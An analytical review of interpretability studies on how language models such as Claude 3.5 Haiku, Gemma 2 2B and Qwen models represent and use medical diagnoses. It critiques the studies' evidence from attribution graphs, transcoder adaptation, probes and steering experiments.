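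### Neck stiffness and a rash

The woman with the sudden headache says it is much worse than her usual ones and ibuprofen has not helped. In the graph, features for headaches activate features for subarachnoid haemorrhage and for "thunderclap" headaches, which are severe and come on suddenly. Both groups raise the score of "neck", the first word of the model's answer. More general features for neurological symptoms also contribute, so not all support for the answer comes from features for a specific disease.

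The path through subarachnoid haemorrhage looks like a chain with an unstated diagnosis in the middle. The thunderclap features are harder to classify because they may represent a conclusion about the headache or only restate what the patient said, and researchers differ on what should count as a hop.

The graph also contains features for symptoms of meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain. Lindsey and colleagues find this interesting because meningitis is not a particularly likely diagnosis for this patient, whose description mentions no fever. The meningitis features receive input from the headache and subarachnoid haemorrhage features.

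One possible explanation is that medical texts often discuss the two conditions together, since both can cause a severe headache and a stiff neck. Features for one diagnosis would then have activated features for the other through a learned association, without any new evidence from the patient. This did no obvious harm, because neck stiffness is worth asking about in either case. It could matter more for a patient whose possible diagnoses called for different questions.

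In the third case, the patient has a stiff neck. Features for neck stiffness and pain activate features for meningitis, which raise the score of "rash". This is again a plausible two-step path. The patient also has a temperature of 102.5°F (about 39°C), is confused and has recently been living in a college dormitory, a familiar setting for meningitis outbreaks. Because so many clues point to meningitis, the case is easy and provides little evidence about how the model handles uncertainty.

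After answering, the model wrote that a rash would help distinguish meningitis from other possible causes. Lindsey and colleagues describe a simpler path, in which the meningitis features promote a symptom of meningitis. This path does not require any comparison with other diseases.

The researchers report no interventions for either case, so both paths remain hypotheses about what Claude does. In the meningitis case, a direct association from fever and a stiff neck to a rash could alone have produced the answer. Testing this would require inhibiting the meningitis features and checking whether the model still asked about a rash.

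### Chest pain and the choice between two diagnoses

The man with swollen ankles has trouble keeping up in his regular tennis games and needs to rest after climbing stairs. His graph is the most complicated of the four. Features for swollen ankles and shortness of breath activate features for heart failure, as they should. The heart failure features help raise the score of "chest" and strengthen features for coughing and other respiratory symptoms, which can accompany heart failure.

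Features for acute coronary syndrome and for cardiovascular symptoms in general also raise the score of "chest". Some of this influence passes through features for chest pain. But the acute coronary features receive only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt, and it is unclear what activated them. They may have responded to the general subject of heart disease, or to a request that invites the model to look for an emergency. The main cause could also be in a part of the computation that the graph does not capture.

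Chest pain is a good symptom to ask this patient about because it is more typical of acute coronary syndrome than of heart failure. A doctor might ask about it for that reason, but the model could have reached the same question without comparing the diagnoses.

Suppose a patient is equally likely to have disease A or disease B, and we can ask about one of two symptoms. The frequencies below are invented.

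| Symptom | Frequency in A | Frequency in B | Probability of A if the patient has the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 70% | 65% | 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.65) = 52% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 40% | 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) = 11% |

We would learn almost nothing about which disease the patient has by asking about fatigue. Asking about chest pain would be much more useful, since a yes would make B far more likely than A.

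Now suppose that each disease promotes its own symptoms in proportion to how common they are. Fatigue would score 0.70 + 0.65 = 1.35 and chest pain only 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, so the model would ask about fatigue. Adding up support in this way favours symptoms that the diagnoses share, but to tell the diagnoses apart, the model has to ask about symptoms on which they differ.

In the real graph, the features for heart failure and acute coronary syndrome both push towards "chest", as we would expect if the model were adding up support from each diagnosis. The model could still be comparing the two diagnoses, because the graph could miss a comparison that took place in the attention patterns or involved inactive features.

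Lindsey and colleagues say they cannot tell from the graph whether the model considered how likely chest pain would be under each diagnosis, or whether it was influenced by the knowledge that acute coronary syndrome is immediately life-threatening. The model mentioned urgency in its written rationale, but only after it had answered.

The same uncertainty applies to the preeclampsia case. Two diagnoses were active, but the path to the answer ran from the leading one to symptoms that would confirm it. Queloz and Beckmann are therefore too generous when they compare the model's use of rival hypotheses to a differential diagnosis. A question about vision would help to separate preeclampsia from gallbladder disease, but nothing in that path shows that the model selected it for this purpose. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the model ever selects a question to separate two roughly equally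 weighted diagnoses, and whether an attribution graph could reveal this.

### How far the four cases reach

Lindsey and colleagues present the medical examples as a proof of concept. They chose simple cases with textbook symptoms and note that doctors usually face much more ambiguous cases with many possible courses of action. Even in the preeclampsia case, their diagram omits many active features for other medical concepts, including some with no obvious relevance to the diagnosis.

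The researchers' general impression is that part of the model's reasoning often follows logical steps, while many heuristics (rules of thumb), some less clinically sound than others, operate in parallel. They also warn that the preeclampsia study does not show that interpretability tools are good enough to justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that Claude used preeclampsia as an intermediate step rather than going straight from the symptoms to the answer. The inhibition result is better evidence that Claude used this step than that it took no shortcut, because a model can do both at the same time, as the Dallas case showed.

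They think the finding can justify trust only in this type of diagnosis for this type of case, because the connections involved are specific to preeclampsia. They contrast this with a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B that uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Because that circuit is general, it gives us some reason to expect correct answers to new addition problems. The four medical graphs don't establish a comparably general circuit for diagnosis. A model could connect preeclampsia to its symptoms correctly and still lack the right connections for a rarer disease.

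These cases have also become harder to follow up. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 3.5 Haiku as retired since 19 February 2026, so requests to the model on Anthropic's own platforms now fail. Outside researchers never had the access to its internal activity that circuit tracing requires, but they could previously send it altered versions of the four descriptions and compare the answers. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access when it retires models, and has committed to preserving the weights long term, so its own researchers could still attempt the missing disease swap. Newer Haiku models are available, but researchers would have to trace them separately to find out whether they handle these patients the same way.

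## The two pathways in Gemma 2 2B before and after medical training

Gemma 2 2B is a small open-weight model from Google, so researchers can examine its internal activity and train it further. In *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2026) traced how it diagnosed patients before and after they trained it on medical questions. They conclude that LLMs diagnose through two parallel mechanisms, pattern matching and multi-hop reasoning, and that medical training improved the model's reasoning. Their claim is broader than the one Lindsey and colleagues made about Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their evidence is weaker because the conference paper reports no interventions.

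### Training the MLPs and leaving attention alone

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 10,178 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and on question-and-answer examples from two other datasets, 853 from Symptom2Disease and 13,310 from DDXPlus. They updated only the MLP weights and left the attention weights unchanged.

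The medical training changed only the MLPs because transcoders imitate MLPs and cannot represent a change in attention. If the training had also changed attention, the method would have missed part of its effect.

Attention patterns can change even when the attention weights stay fixed. The model uses these weights to compute attention from the residual stream, and the retrained MLPs write different information into that stream. The tuned model could therefore attend to different symptoms than the base model, and an attribution graph would not show why.

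The restriction also makes the tuned model unusual. *Beyond Learning* (2026) reports that when components were transplanted between Gemma 2 2B and Google's instruction-tuned version of it, the most effective sets consisted mainly of attention modules. This suggests that ordinary instruction tuning changes a good deal outside the MLPs. Tan and colleagues' findings may not hold for a medical model whose developers trained all of it.

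### How much the training helped

*CUPCase* (Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of rare diseases and unusual presentations drawn from 3,562 published case reports, with four possible diagnoses for each patient. Tan and colleagues used it to compare the base model with two tuned versions. They also compared the models' free-text diagnoses using BERTScore, which measures how similar each one is to the correct diagnosis.

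| Version of Gemma 2 2B | Accuracy | Equivalent number correct out of 3,562 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.79% | 1,809 | 51.21 |
| Only the MLPs tuned | 52.27% | 1,862 | 56.36 |
| All parameters tuned | 50.06% | 1,783 | 54.18 |

The best version beat the base model by 1.48 percentage points, or 53 patients if the researchers used the whole benchmark. They do not state how many cases they used or give a margin of error.

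The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.84 percentage points for the base model on all 3,562 cases. If the two models had answered questions about different patients, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −0.8 to +3.8 points, so the improvement could easily be noise.

But the models presumably answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. The uncertainty then depends on how often only one model was right. If this happened on 10% of questions, the interval would be about 0.4 to 2.5 points, and the gain would be hard to attribute to chance. At 30%, the interval would be −0.3 to 3.3 points, which includes zero. The lower end of the interval reaches zero at roughly 20%, but Tan and colleagues do not report the actual percentage.

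A smaller sample would make the gain even less certain. Perets and colleagues calculated accuracies from repeated samples of 500 cases. *NSIDDx* (2026), a study of a diagnostic system for clinics with few resources, used 750 cases because running the full set took too long. With 500 cases, each model's standard error would be about 2.2 points. These calculations also leave out the variation between training runs, and a second run with a different random seed could produce a slightly better or worse model.

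BERTScore rose by 5.15 points, but it also rose by 2.97 points in the version with all parameters tuned, whose accuracy fell slightly. Both tuned models may have learned to phrase their answers more like the reference diagnoses, which would raise the score without making the diagnoses more accurate.

Even a reliable gain in accuracy would not show how the model reached its answers. The wrong options in CUPCase are official diagnosis codes whose descriptions are similar to the correct diagnosis according to an embedding model (which turns text into numbers so that similar texts have similar numbers). For a patient with Gorlin syndrome, two of the three wrong options end in "right eye". A model could reject such options because of their wording, without working out what was wrong with the patient. GPT-4o reached 76.8% accuracy from the first fifth of each case description and 87.9% from the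 full text, so many questions do not require the whole case.

Absolute accuracy figures are also hard to compare between studies. Tan and colleagues list Llama 3.1 8B at 65.55%, but Perets and colleagues measured 81.02% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Different versions or scoring methods could explain the gap. The accuracy figures do support the modest claim that training only the MLPs did not damage the model.

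### Why the old transcoders failed on the tuned model

Researchers had already trained transcoders, each with about 16,000 features, for every layer of the base model. When Tan and colleagues used them in place of the tuned model's MLPs, the replacement model almost never predicted the same next token as the tuned model.

If Δ(x) is the change that training makes to an MLP's output, then

MLP_tuned(x) = MLP_base(x) + Δ(x).

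A transcoder for the base model approximates MLP_base(x), so it leaves out Δ(x), the change from medical training that the researchers wanted to study. This omission also alters the input to the next layer, whose transcoder leaves out that layer's change too.

The size of the failure is odd, though. The training changed only the MLPs, so replacing all the tuned MLPs with base transcoders removes every effect of the training and leaves the replacement model for the base version of Gemma. Its near-zero agreement with the tuned model means that the two almost never predict the same token, even though the tuned model's accuracy on CUPCase is within two points of the base model's.

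The tuned model may have learned a very different answer format, or the base transcoders may have reproduced even the base model poorly on this text. To tell these apart, we would need to know how well the base transcoders reproduced the base version of Gemma 2 2B on the same questions, which Tan and colleagues do not report. Their base-model comparisons come from Ameisen and colleagues, who used an 18-layer Anthropic model, whereas Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers.

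Other results suggest that near-zero agreement can be avoided. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire's replacement model, built with cross-layer transcoders, reached 59% token accuracy. Older experiments in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* found that sparse autoencoders trained on the base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B largely worked on the chat versions. Autoencoders trained on the base version of the first-generation Gemma 2B did not, so transfer may be unusually difficult in Gemma models.

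### Adapting transcoders cheaply

Rather than train new transcoders from scratch, Tan and colleagues adapted the old ones in two stages. In the first, they gave the transcoders the same medical training as the MLPs:

minimise the average of L(f_TC(x), y)

where x is a question, y is the correct answer in the dataset, and f_TC is the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. In the second stage, they trained each transcoder to match the tuned MLP, with the usual squared error and sparsity penalty.

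The researchers justify the first stage with neural tangent kernel theory, which describes how extremely wide neural networks learn. Under its assumptions, two infinitely wide networks with the same architecture and the same initial outputs will still give the same outputs after training on the same data. A transcoder that starts as a copy of the base MLP should therefore become a copy of the tuned one. The researchers added the second stage because real transcoders have a finite width and a sparsity penalty. Real transcoders also start as imperfect copies of the base MLP.

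The adaptation used about 1 million tokens and 0.2 hours on an H100, a graphics processor for AI work. Tan and colleagues put training from scratch at about 1 billion tokens and 210 hours. The adaptation saves data and compute only if transcoders for the base model already exist. Training the initial transcoders can take more data for larger models. For example, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that required a 10-billion-token dataset.

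The first stage is a problem because it rewards correct answers even on questions that the tuned model gets wrong. If a patient has HIV but the tuned model answers "tuberculosis", faithful transcoders should also lead to "tuberculosis", but the first stage pushes them towards "HIV". They could learn their own way of solving the task, and the second stage might not fully remove it. Tan and colleagues report that the adapted transcoders agree with the model they imitate at least as closely as transcoders trained from scratch do, but the from-scratch figures again come from the 18-layer model.

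Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, avoid training on an answer key. They keep the base MLP and train a small transcoder T to supply the difference, so that

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_tuned(x).

They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version of it trained to write long reasoning. The adapters learned to reproduce the tuned model's outputs and hidden states, whether or not those led to a correct answer. The base model's top next token differed from the tuned model's 39.2% of the time. This fell to 28.5% when they combined the base model's MLPs with the tuned model's attention and other components, and to between 9.2% and 13.6% with the adapters.

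Hu and colleagues also checked the internal steps by using the adapters in only some layers and measuring how much the output changed. When they left out a part of the training that connects layers of the two models, the hidden states still looked similar, but swapping layers between the models disturbed the output much more. A medical study could use the same tests to see whether adapted transcoders reproduce the tuned model's internal steps or just reach similar answers. This would take more compute than Tan and colleagues' method, since Hu and colleagues trained on about 380 million tokens.

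Another option is to train transcoders on the activity of a medical model. SAIL Lab's *MedGemma Circuit Tools* does this for MedGemma 4B, Google's medical version of a newer Gemma model, but so far covers only layers 17 and 29. SAIL Lab trained both transcoders on radiology reports. The one for layer 17 explains 99.6% of the variance in the MLP's output on such reports, 96.5% on clinical questions and 88.4% on Wikipedia text. A transcoder's fit thus depends on the text, so researchers should measure it on the kind of patient description they intend to trace.

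### The HIV case

The main example in the study by Tan and colleagues is a patient with fever, weight loss and thrush, a yeast infection that often affects the mouth. The correct answer is HIV, but the model got it wrong before medical training.

The graph for the base model contains direct links from all three symptoms to HIV. It also contains a chain:

fever → flu → pneumococcal infection → tuberculosis

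Pneumococcus is a bacterium that can cause pneumonia, but a different bacterium causes tuberculosis, so Tan and colleagues classify the chain as false reasoning. The chain still had more influence than the direct links, and the model did not choose HIV.

After medical training, the graph contains a different chain:

viruses and pathogens → opportunistic infections → immune deficiency → HIV

Thrush is an opportunistic infection, meaning one that mainly affects people with weakened immunity. The tuned model gave HIV as its most confident answer. Tan and colleagues describe this as a move from superficial pattern matching towards "genuine causal understanding".

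Their own example suggests that pattern matching works better than that. In the base model, the direct associations pointed to the right disease, but a chain of intermediate steps outweighed them. Without that chain, the model might have answered correctly. Their other published example, a patient with diabetes, also supports this. The base model diagnosed it correctly, mostly through direct links from the symptoms, although the graph also contained mistaken multi-hop paths.

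Two cases are too few to show how often direct associations are right. Both patients also have familiar symptoms of common diseases, for which associations should work well. But the cases show why a doctor shouldn't trust a diagnosis more just because a graph contains several steps.

Tuberculosis was also a defensible answer for this patient, since it can cause fever and weight loss and is common in people with HIV. But the route through flu and pneumococcal infection looks wrong. All three infections affect the lungs, so each could have activated the next through a learned association, much as one headache diagnosis may have activated another in Claude. If the answer depended on those steps, the path would still count as multi-hop reasoning, though poor reasoning.

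The chain after training might contain less inference than its labels suggest. HIV stands for "human immunodeficiency virus", so a feature for immune deficiency could be an early form of the answer. Similarly, "opportunistic infections" could be just a broader name for thrush. The transcoders work one layer at a time, and Ameisen and colleagues found that such transcoders can spread a single idea across many steps, as in their Copenhagen example.

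Tan and colleagues call the multi-hop paths causal. An arrow from immune deficiency to HIV means that the first feature increases the activity of the second in the replacement model. In the patient, HIV causes the immune deficiency. Diagnosis often requires reasoning from effects to causes, so this reversal isn't an error, but the arrow doesn't show that the model represents HIV as the cause.

### Whether the new chain produced the new answer

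The tuned model answered correctly and its graph contained a sensible chain, but the chain may not explain the answer. Medical training could also have strengthened the direct links to HIV or weakened the path to tuberculosis. The invented scores below show how each change could produce the same diagnosis.

| Invented model | HIV score from direct links | HIV score through immune deficiency | Tuberculosis score | Answer | Answer after silencing immune deficiency |
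|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9 | 0 | 1.2 | Tuberculosis | Tuberculosis |
| New chain decides | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 | HIV | Tuberculosis |
| Stronger direct links decide | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | HIV | HIV |
| Weaker path to tuberculosis decides | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | HIV | HIV |

The graphs of all three trained models would include a path through immune deficiency. Silencing that step would change the answer only in the model whose answer depended on the new chain.

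Tan and colleagues could have tried this in Gemma, since the *circuit-tracer* package they cite supports such interventions. They could also have tried a swap like the one from Texas to California, replacing immune deficiency with high blood sugar from the diabetes case and checking whether the answer changed from HIV to diabetes. The examples in the conference paper are graphs without such tests, but the paper refers readers to an extended version for more cases.

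If silencing the immune deficiency features had left the answer unchanged, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the researchers might have missed some of the relevant features. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), suppressing transcoder features for one language and activating those for another switched the language of Gemma 2 2B's translations only 27% of the time.

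Interventions can also show that a path does something simpler than it appears to. The reasoning model that Hu and colleagues studied often writes "Wait" after proposing an answer, as if it had noticed a possible mistake. In the graph for one such "Wait", they found no features that checked the answer or expressed uncertainty. The main contributors were features that promote hesitation words and features that respond to the prompt's formatting. Removing the first group from the adapters reduced the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 1.5 per 1,000 tokens, while removing even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. Suppressing both groups in the actual tuned model also made its answers shorter. The HIV chain has not been tested in a comparable way.

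### Counting good and bad reasoning features

Tan and colleagues also compared larger numbers of features before and after training. They sorted these features into four groups: those that respond to words in the prompt, those on correct reasoning paths, those on wrong reasoning paths and those unrelated to medicine. In the tuned model, more features belonged to the first two groups and fewer to the other two.

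They sorted the features for prompt words and non-medical subjects automatically, using 1,000 diagnostic questions, but labelled the features for correct and wrong reasoning by hand, in graphs from only 10 selected cases. If knowing whether a path ended in the right disease influenced the labellers, the increase in "correct reasoning" could partly reflect more correct answers. Feature labels are also rather imprecise. Neuronpedia lists two automatic descriptions for one transcoder feature in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. One refers to records of doctor's visits and medical procedures, and the other just to "medical context".

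More fundamentally, the comparison changes both the model and the transcoders. The graphs for the base model use the original transcoders, while the graphs for the tuned model use transcoders that were also trained on medical questions. The adapted transcoders might therefore activate more medical features even if the model's reasoning had hardly changed.

A simple control would be to train the original transcoders to match the base model's MLPs on the same medical text, then count the features again. Any remaining increase from the base model to the tuned one would more likely reflect a change in the model itself. Without this control, the feature counts are weak evidence that medical training improved Gemma's reasoning.

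In a separate analysis, Tan and colleagues measured how far training moved the model's internal activity for eight diseases. The shifts were relatively small for diabetes and cancer, and larger for HIV, migraine and psoriasis. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned enough about the more common diseases. If so, training may have affected a typical diagnosis much less than it affected the paper's main example, HIV.

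### The same link can count as a hop or as pattern matching

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku about the pregnant woman with high blood pressure, the answer was a symptom and the diagnosis was an intermediate step. Tan and colleagues asked Gemma for the diagnosis. A direct link from symptoms to a disease is therefore one hop of a chain in the Claude study but counts as pattern matching in the Gemma study.

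We can see the difference by imagining two questions about the patient with thrush.

| Question | Possible path | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Which disease does the patient have? | Symptoms → HIV | Pattern matching |
| Which disease does the patient have? | Symptoms → immune deficiency → HIV | Multi-hop reasoning |
| Which test should the doctor order? | Symptoms → HIV test | Pattern matching |
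| Which test should the doctor order? | Symptoms → HIV → HIV test | Multi-hop reasoning |

The first and last paths could use the same connection from the symptoms to HIV. To give the multi-hop answer, the model would only need to use the diagnosis for one more step, without understanding the patient any better.

The two studies also use different standards of evidence for multi-hop reasoning. Tan and colleagues apply the term to any path in the graph that runs through intermediate medical concepts. Lindsey and colleagues backed the preeclampsia path with an intervention, so it is well supported as multi-hop reasoning, whereas the HIV path is only a candidate.

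These studies therefore don't show that Claude reasons in steps where Gemma relies on associations, or that Gemma needed medical training before it could do what Claude does. To compare the models, researchers would have to give them the same patients and questions and intervene on the same intermediate diagnoses. They can already run Gemma's side of that experiment. Asking the base model which test to order for the patient with thrush would show whether its direct association between thrush and HIV, which was outweighed by tuberculosis when the question was about the disease, can serve as the first hop of a chain.

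## Clinical concepts inside models: what probes and steering show

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. Other researchers use thousands of patient records to look for patterns of activity in a model that correlate with a type of disease. Some then change the pattern to see whether the model's answers change.

### Information a model contains and information it uses

If a probe can tell patients with preeclampsia from other patients, the disease is decodable from the model's activations. But the probe may have made the diagnosis itself. Suppose that the model represents only two facts, that the patient is pregnant and that her blood pressure is high, each as 1 if true and 0 if false. A probe could learn the rule

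score = pregnant + high blood pressure

and report preeclampsia whenever the score reaches 2. It would do well on typical patients even if the model never combined the two findings.

A model can also represent the right category clearly and still not use it. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort hospital notes into 17 disease categories by answering with a letter. II-Medical-8B, a medically trained Qwen model, gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes and scored 6.2%, close to the 5.9% expected from guessing. Yet its internal activity separated the categories more strongly than that of any other model in the study, so someone who looked only at a probe would have expected it to do well.

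In multi-hop reasoning, the answer depends on an intermediate step, such as a diagnosis. Decoding the diagnosis from a model's activations does not establish that dependence, so an intervention is also needed. Removing the diagnosis's representation shows whether the original answer depended on it, while adding the representation shows only that later layers can respond to it.

*PSF-Med* (2026) reports that MedGemma 4B answered differently when researchers reworded questions about chest X-rays. They found a feature in the model that tracked how the question was framed. In 158 cases where the answer had flipped, removing this feature recovered 45% of the decision margin, so the flips depended partly on it.

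### Turning hospital notes into directions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries from the research database MIMIC-IV. Professional coders had already labelled each summary with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The researchers kept only the chapter of each primary code, a broad category such as circulatory or respiratory disease. They tested five Qwen and six Gemma models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, using about half the summaries for the largest models.

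For each note, they averaged the residual stream over all the tokens at a given layer and used an SAE to rewrite the average as sparse features. The direction for a chapter C is then

v(C) = W × (mean features of notes in C − mean features of all other notes)

where W is the SAE's decoder, which converts features back into the residual stream's coordinates. If a feature has an average activation of 0.6 on circulatory notes and 0.1 on the rest, it contributes 0.5 times its own direction. A feature that is equally active in both groups contributes nothing, so general hospital language should cancel out. The researchers computed the directions on half of the notes and measured their effects on the other half.

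The resulting representations are called "concept centers". However, the formula gives a direction for any difference between two groups of notes. If cardiologists used more bullet points than other doctors, bullet points would become part of the circulatory direction.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports that some features of ClinicalBERT, an older model for medical text, respond to line breaks, list markers and the placeholders that replace personal details in MIMIC notes. According to the paper, such patterns may correlate with patients' outcomes across a dataset without directly reflecting their physiology.

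### What the features respond to

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured separation with the AUC, the probability that a random note from the chapter activates a feature more strongly than a random note from elsewhere. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the best layer, the best single feature reached 0.80–0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70–0.90 in the Gemma models. A probe that could use all the activations reached 0.90–0.93 in ten of the eleven models. One feature does nearly as well as the full probe, so the probe is less likely to have assembled the category from scattered clues.

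The features could still be responding to disease names. To test this, the researchers counted how many of the ten best features for each chapter became active on other kinds of text.

| Text given to the Qwen models | Average number of the ten features active |
|---|---|
| Full notes from the same chapter | 10, by construction |
| A diagnosis alone, such as "acute myocardial infarction" | 2.0–2.7 |
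| The title of the chapter | 1.3–2.9 |
| Full notes from the neighbouring chapter | 0.3–0.6 |
| Sentences about geography, sport and food | 0.016 or less |

The weak response to bare disease names is evidence against simple name matching. Text length can't fully explain the difference, because full notes from the neighbouring chapter activated even fewer features than the short labels did.

But the first row probably doesn't describe a typical note. If all ten features were active on every note from their own chapter and on only 6% of notes from the next one, they would separate those two groups with an average AUC of at least 0.94. The best features reached only 0.80–0.92 against all other chapters, so the drop from 10 to 2.7 probably exaggerates how much the features depend on the full story.

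A feature that does not respond to a disease's name may still respond to related words. A note about a heart attack is likely to include "aspirin", "troponin" and "catheterisation", and those words could identify the chapter without any inference about the patient. A classifier that only counts words would test this possibility, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues do not report one. If it separated the chapters equally well, the AUCs would be weak evidence of medical reasoning.

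The results at early layers make the omission more serious. Before the first layer, each token is just a fixed vector, so the average over a note of T tokens is

average = sum over all tokens w of (n(w) / T) × e(w)

where n(w) is the number of times that token w occurs and e(w) is its vector. A linear probe on this average is exactly a weighted word count. Later layers add context, but the chapters were almost as separable in the earliest layers as in any others. We would expect this if vocabulary did most of the work. It is also possible that later layers replace the vocabulary signal with a real conclusion about the patient that happens to separate the chapters equally well.

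The researchers also applied their directions to patients' questions, which differ from hospital notes in length and style. In the Qwen models, the directions kept 45–86% of their advantage over chance. They therefore capture more than the layout of a discharge summary, although medical vocabulary shared by both kinds of text could explain why they still work.

Even if the directions represent meaning, an ICD chapter is too broad to serve as the intermediate step in most diagnostic chains. Preeclampsia, for example, belongs to the chapter on complications of pregnancy and childbirth. The phrase "30 weeks pregnant" might be enough to activate the direction for that chapter, without the model using the patient's blood pressure. The model would still have to identify preeclampsia to have a basis for asking about vision, because other conditions in the chapter call for other questions.

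### Steering the answer and the four controls

In the steering test, the researchers gave each model a note and the list of 17 chapters, then added the direction of the correct chapter to the residual stream at the last token. They tried many strengths at every layer, used half of the notes to choose the best combination of layer and strength, and measured its effect on the other half.

The probability of the correct letter rose by 4 to 8 percentage points in the Qwen models. In Qwen3-8B-Base, for example, it rose from about 38% to 44%. The Gemma models gained between 0.1 and 1.9 points, and the confidence interval included zero for two of the six. Pushing in the opposite direction lowered the probability of the correct letter.

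Because the researchers chose the direction from the known diagnosis, the test shows how a model responds to a correct hint. They planned four controls to find out whether the medical content of the hint mattered.

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests | Result reported for the letter task |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the chapter labels before computing the directions | The procedure finds a helpful direction even without real disease groups | No figures |
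| Add the direction of a wrong chapter | Any push towards medical content helps | No figures |
| Add a random direction of the same strength | Any disturbance helps | The correct chapter did better in nine of eleven models |
| Add the direction that directly raises the correct letter's score | The chapter direction just favours a letter | No similar gain, and a cosine similarity of only 0.003 between the two directions in Qwen3-8B-Base |

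In the pretrained Gemma 3 27B, the correct direction raised the probability by only 0.15 points, while random directions lowered it by 3.2. The "chapter-specific" effect of 3.3 points is the difference between the two, so nearly all of it comes from the drop that random directions caused. In MedGemma 4B, random directions raised the probability slightly more than the correct one did. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the SAE, which they took from the non-medical model that MedGemma is based on. They conclude that all eleven models causally use the concepts, but only the Qwen results support this well.

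The wrong-chapter control would have been especially informative about the two routes. If adding the respiratory direction while the model read about a heart patient made it choose the respiratory letter, the result would resemble the swaps in the Dallas experiment. But this control was designed to measure only the probability of the correct letter, which could fall just because the intervention damaged the model's processing.

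Two features of the prompt make the test less like diagnosis. The notes included the "Discharge Diagnosis" section, so the model could read the answer and look up its category, unless that section was cut off in a very long note. The printed prompt also pairs eleven of the 17 chapter names with the wrong codes. It gives codes 390–459, which ICD-9 uses for circulatory disease, to the sense organs, and shifts every later name by one place. The list therefore has no chapter for injuries, although the researchers mention one elsewhere in the paper.

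If the models were given this list, some may have been uncertain between the name and the code, which would have left more room for a hint to help. The researchers probably sorted the notes correctly, since they list only 89 under sense organs and 1,000 under circulatory disease. But their counts add up to 9,217 notes rather than 8,617, so the table may contain other mistakes.

Even a flawless version of this test would not demonstrate multi-hop reasoning, because the chapter is the answer to the question, and turning "circulatory disease" into the letter H only changes the format. Asking which specialist the patient should see would have been a better test.

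The study shows that readable information can have very different effects at different depths. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the chapters were about equally separable at two depths, but going from the weakest to the strongest steering setting changed the correct letter's probability by 28.3 percentage points at one depth and 2.2 at the other. The most effective layers in the Qwen models were roughly 60–85% of the way through the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that these layers determine how a model expresses what it has computed. Their explanation doesn't fit the Gemma models, which responded best to steering between layers 2 and 11, all within the first third of the network.

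The effect of steering also depends on how researchers calculate the direction. A simpler method subtracts the average activations directly, without an SAE. At the same layer and strength in Qwen3-8B-Base, the SAE direction raised the correct letter's probability by 3.8 points, while the simpler one lowered it by 0.5. This may be because the simpler direction contains more activity that correlates with the chapter but plays no part in the answer. Other researchers have found the simpler method better, so this result may not generalise.

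### Hints during a written diagnosis

The researchers also steered three models during free-text diagnosis. They applied the correct chapter's direction at every token and tested 1,624 notes per model.

| Model | Extra correct answers per 100 notes | Answers that changed | Wrong to right / right to wrong (calculated) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.1 | 74 | 46 / 28 | 0.047 |
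| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 2.3 | 136 | 87 / 49 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 1.2 | 118 | 69 / 49 | 0.080 |

The paper calls these additional correct diagnoses, but it counted any answer in the right chapter as correct, so "heart failure" would have passed for a patient with a heart attack. The gains are also small, and only one of the three is convincing by itself. Still, in all three models the correct direction did best, a random one came second and one for a wrong chapter did worst. This consistent order is some evidence that the medical content of the direction affects what a model writes.

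The researchers also tried giving the hint in words. Telling ten models that they were specialists in the relevant field raised accuracy on the letter task by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points. The two tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but these results don't suggest that an internal hint works better than a sentence in the prompt. Naming the wrong specialty made little difference, which suggests that the models relied mainly on the note.

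In another experiment, a senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared answers to 38 orthopaedic cases without knowing how the researchers had produced the answers. The raters preferred the answer with more musculoskeletal activity 56% of the time, which could be chance. In the quarter of pairs where activity differed most, they preferred it 76% of the time.

The experiment did not change that activity, so it provides no evidence that the activity improved the answers. One role told the model it was a specialist in another field, and a rater complained that some of the resulting answers brought in irrelevant blood disorders. An answer that stays on bones and joints should contain more musculoskeletal activity, and an orthopaedic surgeon should prefer it.

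### Where medical information appears in Llama 3.3 70B

An SAE covers only one layer, so it doesn't provide a complete account of how a model gets from prompt to answer, as *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* points out. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, take a coarser approach. They compare whole layers to find out where five models, including Llama 3.3 70B, process different kinds of medical information. They used four techniques:

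- They compressed the activations with UMAP, which tries to keep similar points close together, and measured how well related prompts formed clusters.
- They used gradients to estimate which layers' weights the answer was most sensitive to.
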